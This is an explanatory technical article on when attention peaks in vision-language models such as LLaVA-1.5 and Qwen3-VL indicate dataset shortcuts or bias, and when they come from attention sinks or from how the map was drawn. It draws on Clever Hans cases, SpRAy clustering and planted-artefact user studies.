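# Interpreting attention concentrations in vision-language models as evidence of bias or artefacts

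## What an attention map of an image shows

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. One of its basic operations, attention, computes how strongly each element of the input feeds into the processing of the others. An attention map shows these strengths, read from the running model, as colours over the image. Researchers commonly treat the map as a record of where the model looked, and often it seems to be one. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes maps of LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023, in which the patches that show a bird are bright for the word "bird". But the maps also have bright patches on things unrelated to the word, and these patches stay the same for every word.

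A bright spot like this is an attention concentration, or peak, meaning an image region that receives many times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. A peak in an empty corner has several possible explanations. One is that many of the training pictures had a watermark there and the model learned to rely on it. Assessing that explanation requires some knowledge of what the numbers in the map are and which part of the model they come from.

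### From pixels to answer

The model first divides the image into a grid of square patches. In LLaVA-1.5, the image is 336 by 336 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, so the grid is 24 by 24, or 576 patches. The model then puts each patch's pixel values into a single list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. After this step, the model works only with vectors.

The patch vectors go into the vision encoder, a transformer whose layers each apply attention and then a small feed-forward network. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP adds one vector that belongs to no patch, the summary token (written as CLS in papers), which collects information about the whole image. Every patch vector can also take in information from every other, so by the last layer, the vector that started as the top-left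 patch may carry information from anywhere in the picture. When an attention map colours that vector's cell, it marks only where the vector started.

A connector then converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that a language model can take as input. The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single learned matrix. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a two-layer network instead. Both designs keep one image token per patch. Other models use a resampler such as the Q-Former, which condenses the patches into fewer tokens that no longer correspond to squares of the picture.

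Finally, the language model backbone receives the image and text tokens in one sequence, normally with the image before the question, and generates the answer one token at a time. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, image tokens that precede the question therefore cannot receive any information from it. The model has to select what matters for a given question at the question and answer tokens, when they attend to the image tokens.

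Current models keep this design but make it harder to match tokens to parts of the image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, but the encoder accepts images at varying resolutions, so the number of image tokens also varies. The connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token. With the 16-pixel patches that *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists for the smallest version, each image token corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone. Some LLaVA versions instead cut a large image into tiles. For an image of 672 by 672 pixels, *Script* (2025) reports 2,880 tokens, with 576 for each of four tiles and 576 for a shrunken copy of the whole image. Every object therefore appears twice in the sequence, and whoever draws the map has to decide which copy's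 attention to show.

### Softmax attention

The formula behind nearly all these maps comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For each token a layer computes three vectors, called query, key and value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. Take a token i that gathers information and a token j that may supply some:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

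αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in the key. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the division keeps the scores in a workable range. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum over all tokens m that i may attend to. The third line adds up the values vⱼ in proportion to these weights, and the sum oᵢ goes on to the next step. An attention map shows the weights αᵢⱼ from one chosen token i to each image token j. It leaves out the values, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value looks important on the map but adds almost nothing to oᵢ.

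The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. If 575 of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens have equal scores and the remaining one scores 5.3 higher, that token receives a quarter of the attention that goes to the image.

Because of this division, the weights of each query must sum to one. Even if nothing in the input is relevant to token i, the softmax still distributes the full weight among the tokens. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls this a forced choice and discusses an alternative, softmax-off-by-one, which adds a constant to the denominator so that all the weights can shrink together. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports a small experiment on an artificial task built around a trigger token. A one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position other than the trigger. A model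 that differed only in using ReLU (a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise) performed comparably, with weights on the first token close to zero. Large vision-language models differ greatly from this toy setting, but they use the same softmax and also have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive high attention whatever the query.

Each layer runs several copies of the attention computation, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. A single image and question therefore produce many attention maps.

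### Where a map comes from

A map from the vision encoder usually takes the summary token as the query and colours each patch by the weight it receives. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of which image tokens a model can do without, used this method for CLIP. SigLIP, another widely used encoder, has no summary token, so the study averaged the attention each patch receives from all the others. An encoder map is the same for every question, because the encoder processes the image without the text, but it changes with depth. In one example image, *BtsPruner* (2026) found that patches at layer 9 of LLaVA-1.5's encoder attended mostly to their surroundings, while by layer 17 attention from all over the image had converged on a few positions.

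In cross-attention, queries come from one set of vectors, and keys and values come from another. In a Q-Former, a small set of learned queries attends to the encoder's patches, while some models insert cross-attention layers into the language model. When the keys are all image patches, the weights sum to one over the image alone, even when nothing in the image is relevant to the text. A cross-attention map may or may not depend on the question. In InstructBLIP it can, because the Q-Former also receives the instruction.

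The maps most people have in mind come from the backbone, with text tokens as queries and image tokens as keys, but they differ in which queries and heads they use. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses the last text token to represent the whole question and looks at each head separately. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) averages over all question tokens and all heads in a layer. A map can also use a single word of the answer as the query. In every version, the image and text share a fixed total of attention, and the image often gets little of it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, a single text token received 57% of the question's attention on average.

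*LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on these choices by comparing several maps of the same images, all drawn with LLaVA-1.5. The encoder's summary token attended partly to the foreground objects but put a lot of weight on the background. In the twelfth layer of the backbone, attention from image tokens to other image tokens was skewed towards the bottom of the picture, while attention from text tokens fell on the regions the question asked about. The text-token maps were useful only in the middle layers, because in shallow and deep layers most of the text's attention went to uninformative regions.

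Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion on LLaVA-1.5. They judged the encoder's map the better guide, with the top 20% of image tokens receiving about 80% of the summary token's attention, and found the backbone's text-to-image attention too evenly spread and too dependent on position. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang, Cheng and colleagues wanted to discard tokens as early as possible and so focused mostly on the shallow layers. They too saw the dependence on position weaken after the tenth layer, and Takezoe and colleagues found text attention reliable from about the eighth.

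These depths do not carry over to other models. *Don't Blink* (2026) measured, layer by layer, how well attention picks out the image region that holds the evidence. Attention did this best in layers 0 to 5 of two Qwen models and in layers 15 to 20 of a GLM model. Averaging over all layers mixes the informative layers with the rest.

Some newer backbones have few layers from which an attention map can be drawn. Qwen3.5-4B uses softmax attention in only eight layers; the others use linear attention, which compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size state. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) therefore studies only the 128 heads in those eight layers. Results from *Just MLPs* (2026) suggest that the omitted layers matter less for using the image. Cancelling the image's contribution to all 24 linear-attention layers of a hybrid backbone had a limited effect, whereas blocking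 attention from the text to the image in only two of the softmax layers substantially reduced accuracy on two benchmarks.

Some coloured overlays show quantities other than attention. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents attention maps beside similar-looking "logit lens" maps, which colour each image token by the probability that the model's output layer would assign to a given word at that token.

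### How concentrated is concentrated?

Colours give only a rough idea of how strong a peak is, so studies use numbers. The in-image share of an image token is its attention divided by the attention of all image tokens together:

rⱼ = aⱼ / Σₘ aₘ

Here aⱼ is the weight that token j receives, averaged over the queries and heads the study chose, and the sum runs over the n image tokens. If attention were perfectly even, every token would have a share of 1/n, so multiplying a token's share by n gives how many times the uniform share it receives. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 tokens, the uniform share is 0.17%, so a token with 25% of the in-image attention receives 144 times the uniform share.

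Zhang, Martin and colleagues report that the strongest image token in Qwen3-VL-8B receives a quarter of in-image attention on average. How large a multiple of the uniform share that is depends heavily on the size of the grid. According to Wang and colleagues, a 4K photograph comes to about 8,100 image tokens in Qwen3.5-4B, where the same 25% would be 2,025 times uniform. The 100-fold cut-off that Zhang, Martin and colleagues use to define a visual sink corresponds to 17% of in-image attention on the small grid but 1.2% on the large one, so a multiple is hard to interpret without the number of tokens.

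An in-image share also doesn't show how much of the total attention went to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 57% of the question's attention goes to one text token, so the image gets at most 43%, and a quarter of the image's attention is at most about a tenth of the total. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports the image's share of the total by splitting each generated token's attention into the parts that go to the image, the prompt and the text written so far. A region's share is the sum of its tokens' shares, so a large region gets more attention than a small one even when attention is spread evenly. Wang and colleagues correct for this by comparing a region with a background area of the same size.

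The column sum is the measure of choice inside encoders. It adds up the weight that token j receives from every query:

cⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

Each query's attention weights sum to one, so the average column sum is always one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that flags tokens whose column sum exceeds the average by some large factor, 1,000 in one earlier study. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* instead divides the largest column sum by the median, and finds ratios of up to 353 in SigLIP and 110 in CLIP, against 3.7 in the image generator DiT. CLIP's ratio of 110 comes from its summary token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. For the same peak, the max-to-median ratio is also higher than the multiple of uniform, because the peak takes attention from the other tokens and lowers the median below the average.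 The LLaVA token at 144 times uniform, for example, would have a max-to-median ratio of 192 if all the other image tokens were equal.

Column sums over a whole sequence are misleading in the backbone because the causal mask lets early tokens receive attention from more queries than late ones. If attention were even across a sequence of 650 tokens, the first token's column sum would be about 7 and the last token's would be 0.0015. Using only the question tokens as queries avoids this problem, since every image token comes before all of them.

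### Four meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has several meanings in the literature. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people, such as captioning men in white coats as doctors and women in white coats as nurses. A shortcut, which many papers call a dataset bias or statistical bias, is a decision rule that the model learned from an accidental regularity in its training data, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. Some social biases are shortcuts, but a shortcut need not involve people. Position bias means that attention or accuracy depends on where something lies in the image or the sequence. In a formula, a bias is a constant term, the b in y = Wx + b.

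The last meaning causes the most confusion here. When Su and colleagues list "implicit attention bias" among the explanations for attention sinks, they mean that some tokens serve as a constant term missing from the attention formula. This describes the model's arithmetic and is not evidence about watermarks or stereotypes.

### What can cause a peak

Suppose a map shows one image token receiving 144 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The patch may contain something relevant to the question, such as the object the question is about. It may contain a feature that correlated with the right answer in the training data, which the model learned to use as a shortcut. The model's design may direct attention to that token almost regardless of what the patch shows, because of the softmax, the position encoding or the way the encoder stores information. Or the peak may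 result from how the map was drawn, which involves choosing a layer, averaging over heads and choosing a colour scale.

More than one of these can apply to the same patch. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) found that the deep layers of CLIP's encoder concentrate on lettering in an image, whereas the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL preserved the meaning of the picture despite the added text. A peak on the lettering of a street sign is relevant content when the question is what the sign says, but looks more like a bias CLIP learned in training when the question is how many people are standing under it.

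## The argument from an attention peak to a biased dataset

Suppose someone asks a vision-language model which animal a photograph shows, draws the attention map and finds the brightest patch in the lower left corner, on top of a small copyright notice. A natural conclusion is that many training photographs of this animal had a notice in the corner and that the model learned to answer from it. The conclusion rests on four premises:

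1. The bright patch shows the model's attention and does not come from the way someone drew the map.
2. The attention responds to what is in the corner, so it would move if the notice moved.
3. The answer depends on the corner.
4. The model learned this dependence from a regularity in its training data that is not part of the task.

The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion (0.8⁴).

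The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the bright patch comes from how the map was drawn, the map is not evidence about whether the model relies on copyright notices. If the attention does not depend on the corner's content, the patch would be just as bright over plain grass. Removing that image token could still change the answer, because the encoder may have added information about the animal to it. Someone who tested only whether the token matters would then wrongly attribute the change to the notice.

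If the answer does not depend on the corner, the model detects the notice but does not use it as a shortcut, at least for this question. The training data may still have contained many such notices.

When only the last premise is false, the model does use what is in the corner, but either the corner contains relevant evidence, such as a hoof, or the model learned to use it from something other than the data the observer has in mind. For example, the dependence might come from the image encoder, which LLaVA-1.5 takes from CLIP. The data used to train LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions might then contain no copyright notices, and cleaning that data would not remove the dependence.

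### The copyright notice on horse photographs

The cases that made the inference persuasive date from 2016 to 2020 and concern image classifiers, which choose labels from a fixed list. The maps in these cases show relevance or gradients rather than attention. Researchers compute relevance and gradients backwards from the classifier's output.

The best-known case involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examined two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns over fixed areas of the picture. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of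 80.5% and 81.6%.

Their maps looked nothing alike. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the classifier's score for a label, f(x), and distributes it backwards through the layers until every pixel p has a share Rₚ:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and the sum in the denominator runs over all units m that feed into j. The rule thus divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For the neural network, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, while for the Fisher vector classifier most of it lay in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the source of the photograph. A closer look at the collection showed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

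The map alone could be interpreted in more than one way, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, its label changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier's output depended on the tag, and the number of tagged pictures explains why.

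Sorting existing photographs by whether they contained show-jumping hurdles would have been a poorer test of whether a classifier used the hurdles. According to the relevance maps, only the Fisher vector classifier did, yet both classifiers found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles. The neural network's relevance was on the horses themselves, and it did better on these photographs because they often showed horses head-on in mid-jump, a pose it recognised well.

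The two classifiers also show that a model may not use a dataset artefact as a shortcut, so finding the tag in the data would not have been enough to show that either classifier relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the classifiers partly to design, since the Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for each area of the picture and can easily learn a rule about one corner. They also point to the neural network's earlier training on ImageNet, where it had learned what horses look like from more varied pictures.

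This evidence applies only partly to attention maps. LRP distributes the output score over the pixels, so a pixel with high relevance has some connection to the output by construction, whereas a high attention weight doesn't guarantee that a token has one. A bright corner on an attention map is therefore weaker evidence that the answer depends on that corner than a bright corner on an LRP map.

### Cartons, doctors and nurses

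Many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have a similar artefact, Chinese characters across the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that a domain name or timestamp also often appears in the bottom right corner. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) found both marks in LRP maps of VGG-16, a widely used neural network.

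To check this interpretation, they pasted the Chinese characters onto every picture in a validation set of 100 classes and compared two versions of VGG-16. One was trained further on the original pictures, and the other on pictures where the characters also appeared in classes other than carton, so that they no longer indicated a carton. The second version was clearly more accurate on the pictures with pasted characters and no worse on the originals. This is consistent with the model having learned to link the characters to the label, although practice with partly covered pictures could also have helped.

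*Mark My Words* (2023) tested 20 ImageNet models with Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numeric watermarks at random positions, and measured how well each class's score separated watermarked pictures from clean ones. In the most affected classes, the separation was considerably better for Chinese characters than for the other scripts. All of these watermarks cover part of the picture, so covering alone does not easily explain the difference. *SwordBench* (2026) also uses planted watermarks to test CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

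The third case involves social bias. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the mapping method, describes a VGG-16 network trained to tell doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors turned out to be men and 93% of the nurses women. On pictures with these proportions, a rule that used gender alone would be right about 85% of the time.

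The researchers checked this by changing the training data. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Together with the pattern of errors, this is good evidence that the first network had learned a gender stereotype. It is weaker evidence about which parts of the picture the network used to identify gender, because they didn't cover the faces or swap the hairstyles.

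Grad-CAM itself leaves some doubt on that point. For a label c with score yᶜ, it takes the activation maps Aᵏ from a late layer of the network, gives each map a single weight, and adds them up:

wₖ = average over positions of ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

Grad-CAM weights each activation map by its average gradient, which discards information about location. For example, a map might have two positions, both with activation 1, and a gradient of +3 on the left and −1 on the right. The average is +1, so Grad-CAM colours both positions equally, although the right-hand one lowers the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) identified this averaging as the reason Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to show the locations that a network used. The original Grad-CAM paper had compared its maps with occlusion, which masks patches of the picture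 and measures the change in score. The rank correlation over 2,510 pictures was 0.254, which was higher than for the rival methods but still weak.

An attention peak on a face is also easy to interpret as bias after the fact. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) used Grad-CAM maps to quantify gender bias on a doctor and nurse dataset. When the maps were imperfect, this approach greatly overestimated bias in an unbiased model.

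### Clustering the maps of a whole dataset

Someone who looks through enough maps will eventually find a strange one, and a striking picture says little about how often the model behaves that way. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps of all pictures in a class:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. The PASCAL experiments used a grid of 20 by 20, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
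3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of pictures. The matrix W records the links, with wᵢⱼ = 1 if either map is among the other's k nearest and 0 if not.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where the diagonal matrix D holds the number of links of each map, and find its eigenvalues. (The experiments used a normalised version of L.)
5. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, assign the maps to groups with a standard clustering method, and have a person inspect them.

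The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no links to one another. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, which raises some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. If the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, the maps probably form four groups.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps of horse photographs into four groups. In one group the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other parts of the show-jumping scene. In the remaining two it was on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The source-tag maps probably split into two groups because step 2 puts the same corner text in different cells depending on the shape of the photograph. An artefact that moved freely around the picture would be harder to find this way. The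 neural network's maps of the same photographs formed a single group.

SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network. For some aeroplane pictures, the relevance was on the top and bottom edges, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square inputs, so they had filled the missing areas by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this produced bands of plain blue.

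They tested the explanation by changing the filling. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The dependence was real and came from the combination of the photographs and the preprocessing, so searching the original files for a watermark would not have revealed it.

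A recurring pattern is better evidence than a single map because it is unlikely to be an accident of one picture. The pictures that share the pattern can also be compared with the rest of their class. The tagged horse photographs, for example, all came from the same online image collection. Having a group also makes it possible to test an edit on many pictures.

A recurring attention peak can still come from the model's design. An attention sink that sits in the same corner of every picture recurs more reliably than a watermark would. The horse maps were informative because the bright corner appeared on pictures with the tag and another model did not produce it on the same pictures.

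Recurrence also does not show that the output depends on the pattern. Anders and colleagues found a group of "garbage truck" pictures sharing a watermark that was bright on their LRP maps. When they pasted this watermark onto the validation pictures, accuracy hardly changed, which they called somewhat surprising. The Latin-letter watermark in the corner of the carton pictures also had only a weak effect. It appears in many other classes too, and they suggest that cropping during training often removed it. Both watermarks recur in the data and show up in the maps, and someone reading the maps would have overestimated their importance.

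Anders and colleagues also extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ranking them by how clearly their maps separate into groups. They manually searched the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones for artefacts. Clear separation was a good sign of an artefact, but people still had to judge what each group meant. In "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups showed ordinary trunks, and only the third, with bare male torsos, looked like a shortcut.

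### Looking for an artefact nobody has mentioned

In all these cases, someone eventually recognised the artefact, so we cannot use them to estimate how often people look at a faulty model's maps and notice nothing, or see a fault in a sound model. To measure those rates, researchers need models whose faults they know in advance.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on data with planted artefacts. They used X-rays of hands for estimating bone age, X-rays of knees for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. To test whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the label switched to the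 artefact's class. They counted a model as relying on the artefact if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every artefact and class.

The researchers tested four kinds of gradient map but no attention maps. They knew where each artefact was, so they could compare every map with an ideal one that marked only the artefact. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high.

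On pictures with a tag, the maps of models that relied on it did mark it, with similarities from 0.47 to 0.88. But the maps of normal models often marked it too:

| Map | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
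| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

With plain gradients on dogs, the model that ignored the tag matched the ideal map slightly better than the model that depended on it. A viewer with only this map could not have told which model was faulty. The difference was larger for hands, but the normal models still scored between 0.46 and 0.61.

Blur caused the opposite problem. Models relied on it heavily, but their maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal map. A blurred background covers much of the picture and has no distinct shape for a map to highlight.

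Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who does not know about the artefact and has only ordinary pictures without it. They compared the maps that faulty and normal models produced for such pictures. For the tag, guided backpropagation gave similarities of 0.64 to 0.75, so the two models' maps looked much the same. The other three methods gave 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the study's own scale. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not alert the user. That seems right for someone who has only one model, but a method that compares its maps with a normal model's might still reveal the artefact.

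They then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely not fit to recommend) to 5 (definitely fit). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on an artefact. In both groups, the faulty model received a median rating of 4 from those who saw no explanation and 3 from those who saw SmoothGrad maps, while normal models received 4. The maps made people more hesitant about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it.

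Only one combination produced a rejection, with a median of 2. The participants in this group knew about possible artefacts and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a label's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. TCAV tests only concepts that someone thinks of, so it works best when the user already has a suspicion. It also gave fewer false alarms than the gradient maps but failed to detect blur.

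Adebayo and colleagues cite related work by other groups. Zhou and colleagues (2021) also trained models with planted artefacts and found that feature maps were ineffective for artefacts that are not visible. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found in a user study that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but only slightly helped them predict its output for new pictures.

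*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply. It proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation reveal unknown artefacts, and concludes in its subtitle that some "may be effective". The two positions are partly compatible, since a statistical measure can detect a difference in an explanation that a person overlooks.

The experiments used a small convolutional network and ResNet-50, a larger one, so their error rates do not carry over to vision-language models, but the design of the test does. Anyone who wants to use attention peaks to detect biased data would first have to show that peaks on an artefact are common in models that rely on it and rare in models that do not.

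### When there is no peak

A map without a suspicious peak is weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts. The simplest reason is that the image may not contain the artefact, as when a model relies on a hospital tag but the X-ray has none to highlight. The map must also explain the right output. In the bone-age experiment, the tag was associated with the pre-puberty class, so that was the label to explain.

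Even with the right pictures, a shortcut can be too diffuse to produce a peak, as with the blurred backgrounds. Clustering many maps can also miss shortcuts. Anders and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in which a fifth of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. The network trained with coloured eights tended to mistake other digits in that colour for eights, but its maps of eights did not separate into groups. Some ImageNet classes with the lowest scores in the team's ranking also contained artefacts.

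Attention maps can also miss a shortcut, because a token with a modest attention weight and a large value vector can influence the answer more than the token with the highest weight. And if the encoder has spread information from a watermark to other tokens, the text tokens can pick it up without attending to the patch that contained the watermark.

The absence of a peak is most informative when investigators already suspect a particular feature and that feature is compact, visible and present in the picture. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient maps usually marked a tag that the model used, so a tag left unmarked on such a map would be some evidence that the model does not rely on it. Without a particular feature in mind, investigators cannot choose pictures that contain it, and a set of maps with no suspicious peaks barely changes the probability that the model has learned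 a shortcut.

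## Patterns created by the method of drawing the map

The method used to average, scale and enlarge attention weights can create or hide a peak. Some popular maps show a quantity that the model does not use to compute its answer.

### Averaging, scaling and enlarging

Take a layer with 32 heads that all give the same total attention to LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. In 31 of the heads this attention is perfectly even, so each patch gets 0.17% of it. The remaining head puts 80% on one patch of sky and spreads the rest evenly. The average for the sky patch is

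(31 × 0.17% + 80%) / 32 ≈ 2.7%

while every other patch averages 0.17%. The averaged map has a single peak at about 15 times the uniform share, and one head produced all of it.

Averaging can also hide a peak. Suppose one of the 31 even heads instead puts 10% of its attention, 58 times the uniform share, on the patch with the object. The object's average rises only to 0.48%. If the colours run from the lowest value on the map to the highest, the object is at 12% of the range and looks nearly as dark as the background.

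That colour scale is called min-max scaling:

colourⱼ = (rⱼ − min r) / (max r − min r)

Min-max scaling gives the highest patch the brightest colour, however small its lead. If only one head in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads favours a sky patch, averaging all 1,024 heads leaves that patch with 0.25% of the attention, or 1.4 times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. After min-max scaling, it is the only bright spot on the map and looks the same as a patch with a quarter of the attention. A colour bar with the actual values, or one fixed scale for all images, avoids this.

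The last step is usually to enlarge the grid to the size of the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, drew maps for five versions of CLIP on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with grids from 7 by 7 to 16 by 16. On the coarsest grid, one cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Linear interpolation, a common method, turns a single bright cell into a smooth blob up to 64 pixels wide. The blob can appear to follow an outline that the model never resolved. If a copyright notice takes up a third of the cell and grass the rest, the map cannot show which one matters.

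### Multiplying layers and weighting by gradients

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the maps of all layers into one. Each layer adds the output of attention to the vector that a token already had, so rollout mixes the head-averaged attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the layers together:

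Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

Row i of R is meant to show how much of each input patch has reached token i by the last layer, L.

Multiplying attention across layers can turn a moderate preference into a dominant peak. Suppose that in each of 12 layers, every patch gives 20% of its attention to the same patch of sky, and the sky patch attends only to itself. Each layer then moves a tenth of the remaining weight to the sky, where it stays. After 12 layers, rollout assigns the sky 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of any other patch's row. If the sky patch also gave itself only 20%, its share would level off at 20%. Any single-layer map of the other patches' attention would look the same in both models.

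Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so the 72% may not correspond to any information about the sky. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found rollout maps of CLIP confusing and attributed this to the very sparse attention in some layers.

Gradient weighting makes a map specific to one output. A method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads. For example, a sky patch with a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.01 gets 0.003, while an object patch with a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.5 gets 0.010, so the object patch becomes the brighter of the two. But setting negative products to zero removes any patch that lowers the score, so a map for "horse" will not show a watermark that counts against that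 label.

This method also depends on the grid. When Li and colleagues applied it to CLIP with a 14 by 14 grid, the maps broke up into isolated dots that were almost the same for different categories. The coarser 7 by 7 version had less of this problem. Someone who saw only the 14 by 14 maps might conclude that the model relies on the same few spots for everything. The two versions are separately trained models, so the grid may not be the only cause of the difference.

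### Attention weight and contribution

Even a correctly drawn attention map leaves out the values, so its brightest token may add little to the output. Kang and colleagues write the output of one attention head for token i as

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼW

where xⱼ is the current vector of token j, and W combines the matrix that produces the values with the one that converts the head's output back to the model's main vector size. Token j therefore adds the vector αᵢⱼxⱼW, and the size of its contribution is the length, or norm, of this vector:

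‖αᵢⱼxⱼW‖ = αᵢⱼ‖xⱼW‖

Consider a token that attends to only two patches:

| Patch | Weight | Transformed value | Norm of value | Contribution | Norm of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| Bird | 0.2 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |

An attention map would peak on the sky, which gets four times as much attention as the bird, even though the bird contributes two and a half times as much as the sky.

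Kobayashi and colleagues proposed these norms for language models in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Kang and colleagues cite it for the finding that sink tokens receive a lot of attention but contribute little. They also measured the same quantity for sinks in images, which a later section covers. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, use a similar norm to decide which image tokens a model should keep for context.

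The norm has limits too. Contributions from different heads can cancel, so the vectors need to be added before taking the norm. For example, contributions of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from two heads sum to zero, although their norms sum to 2. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

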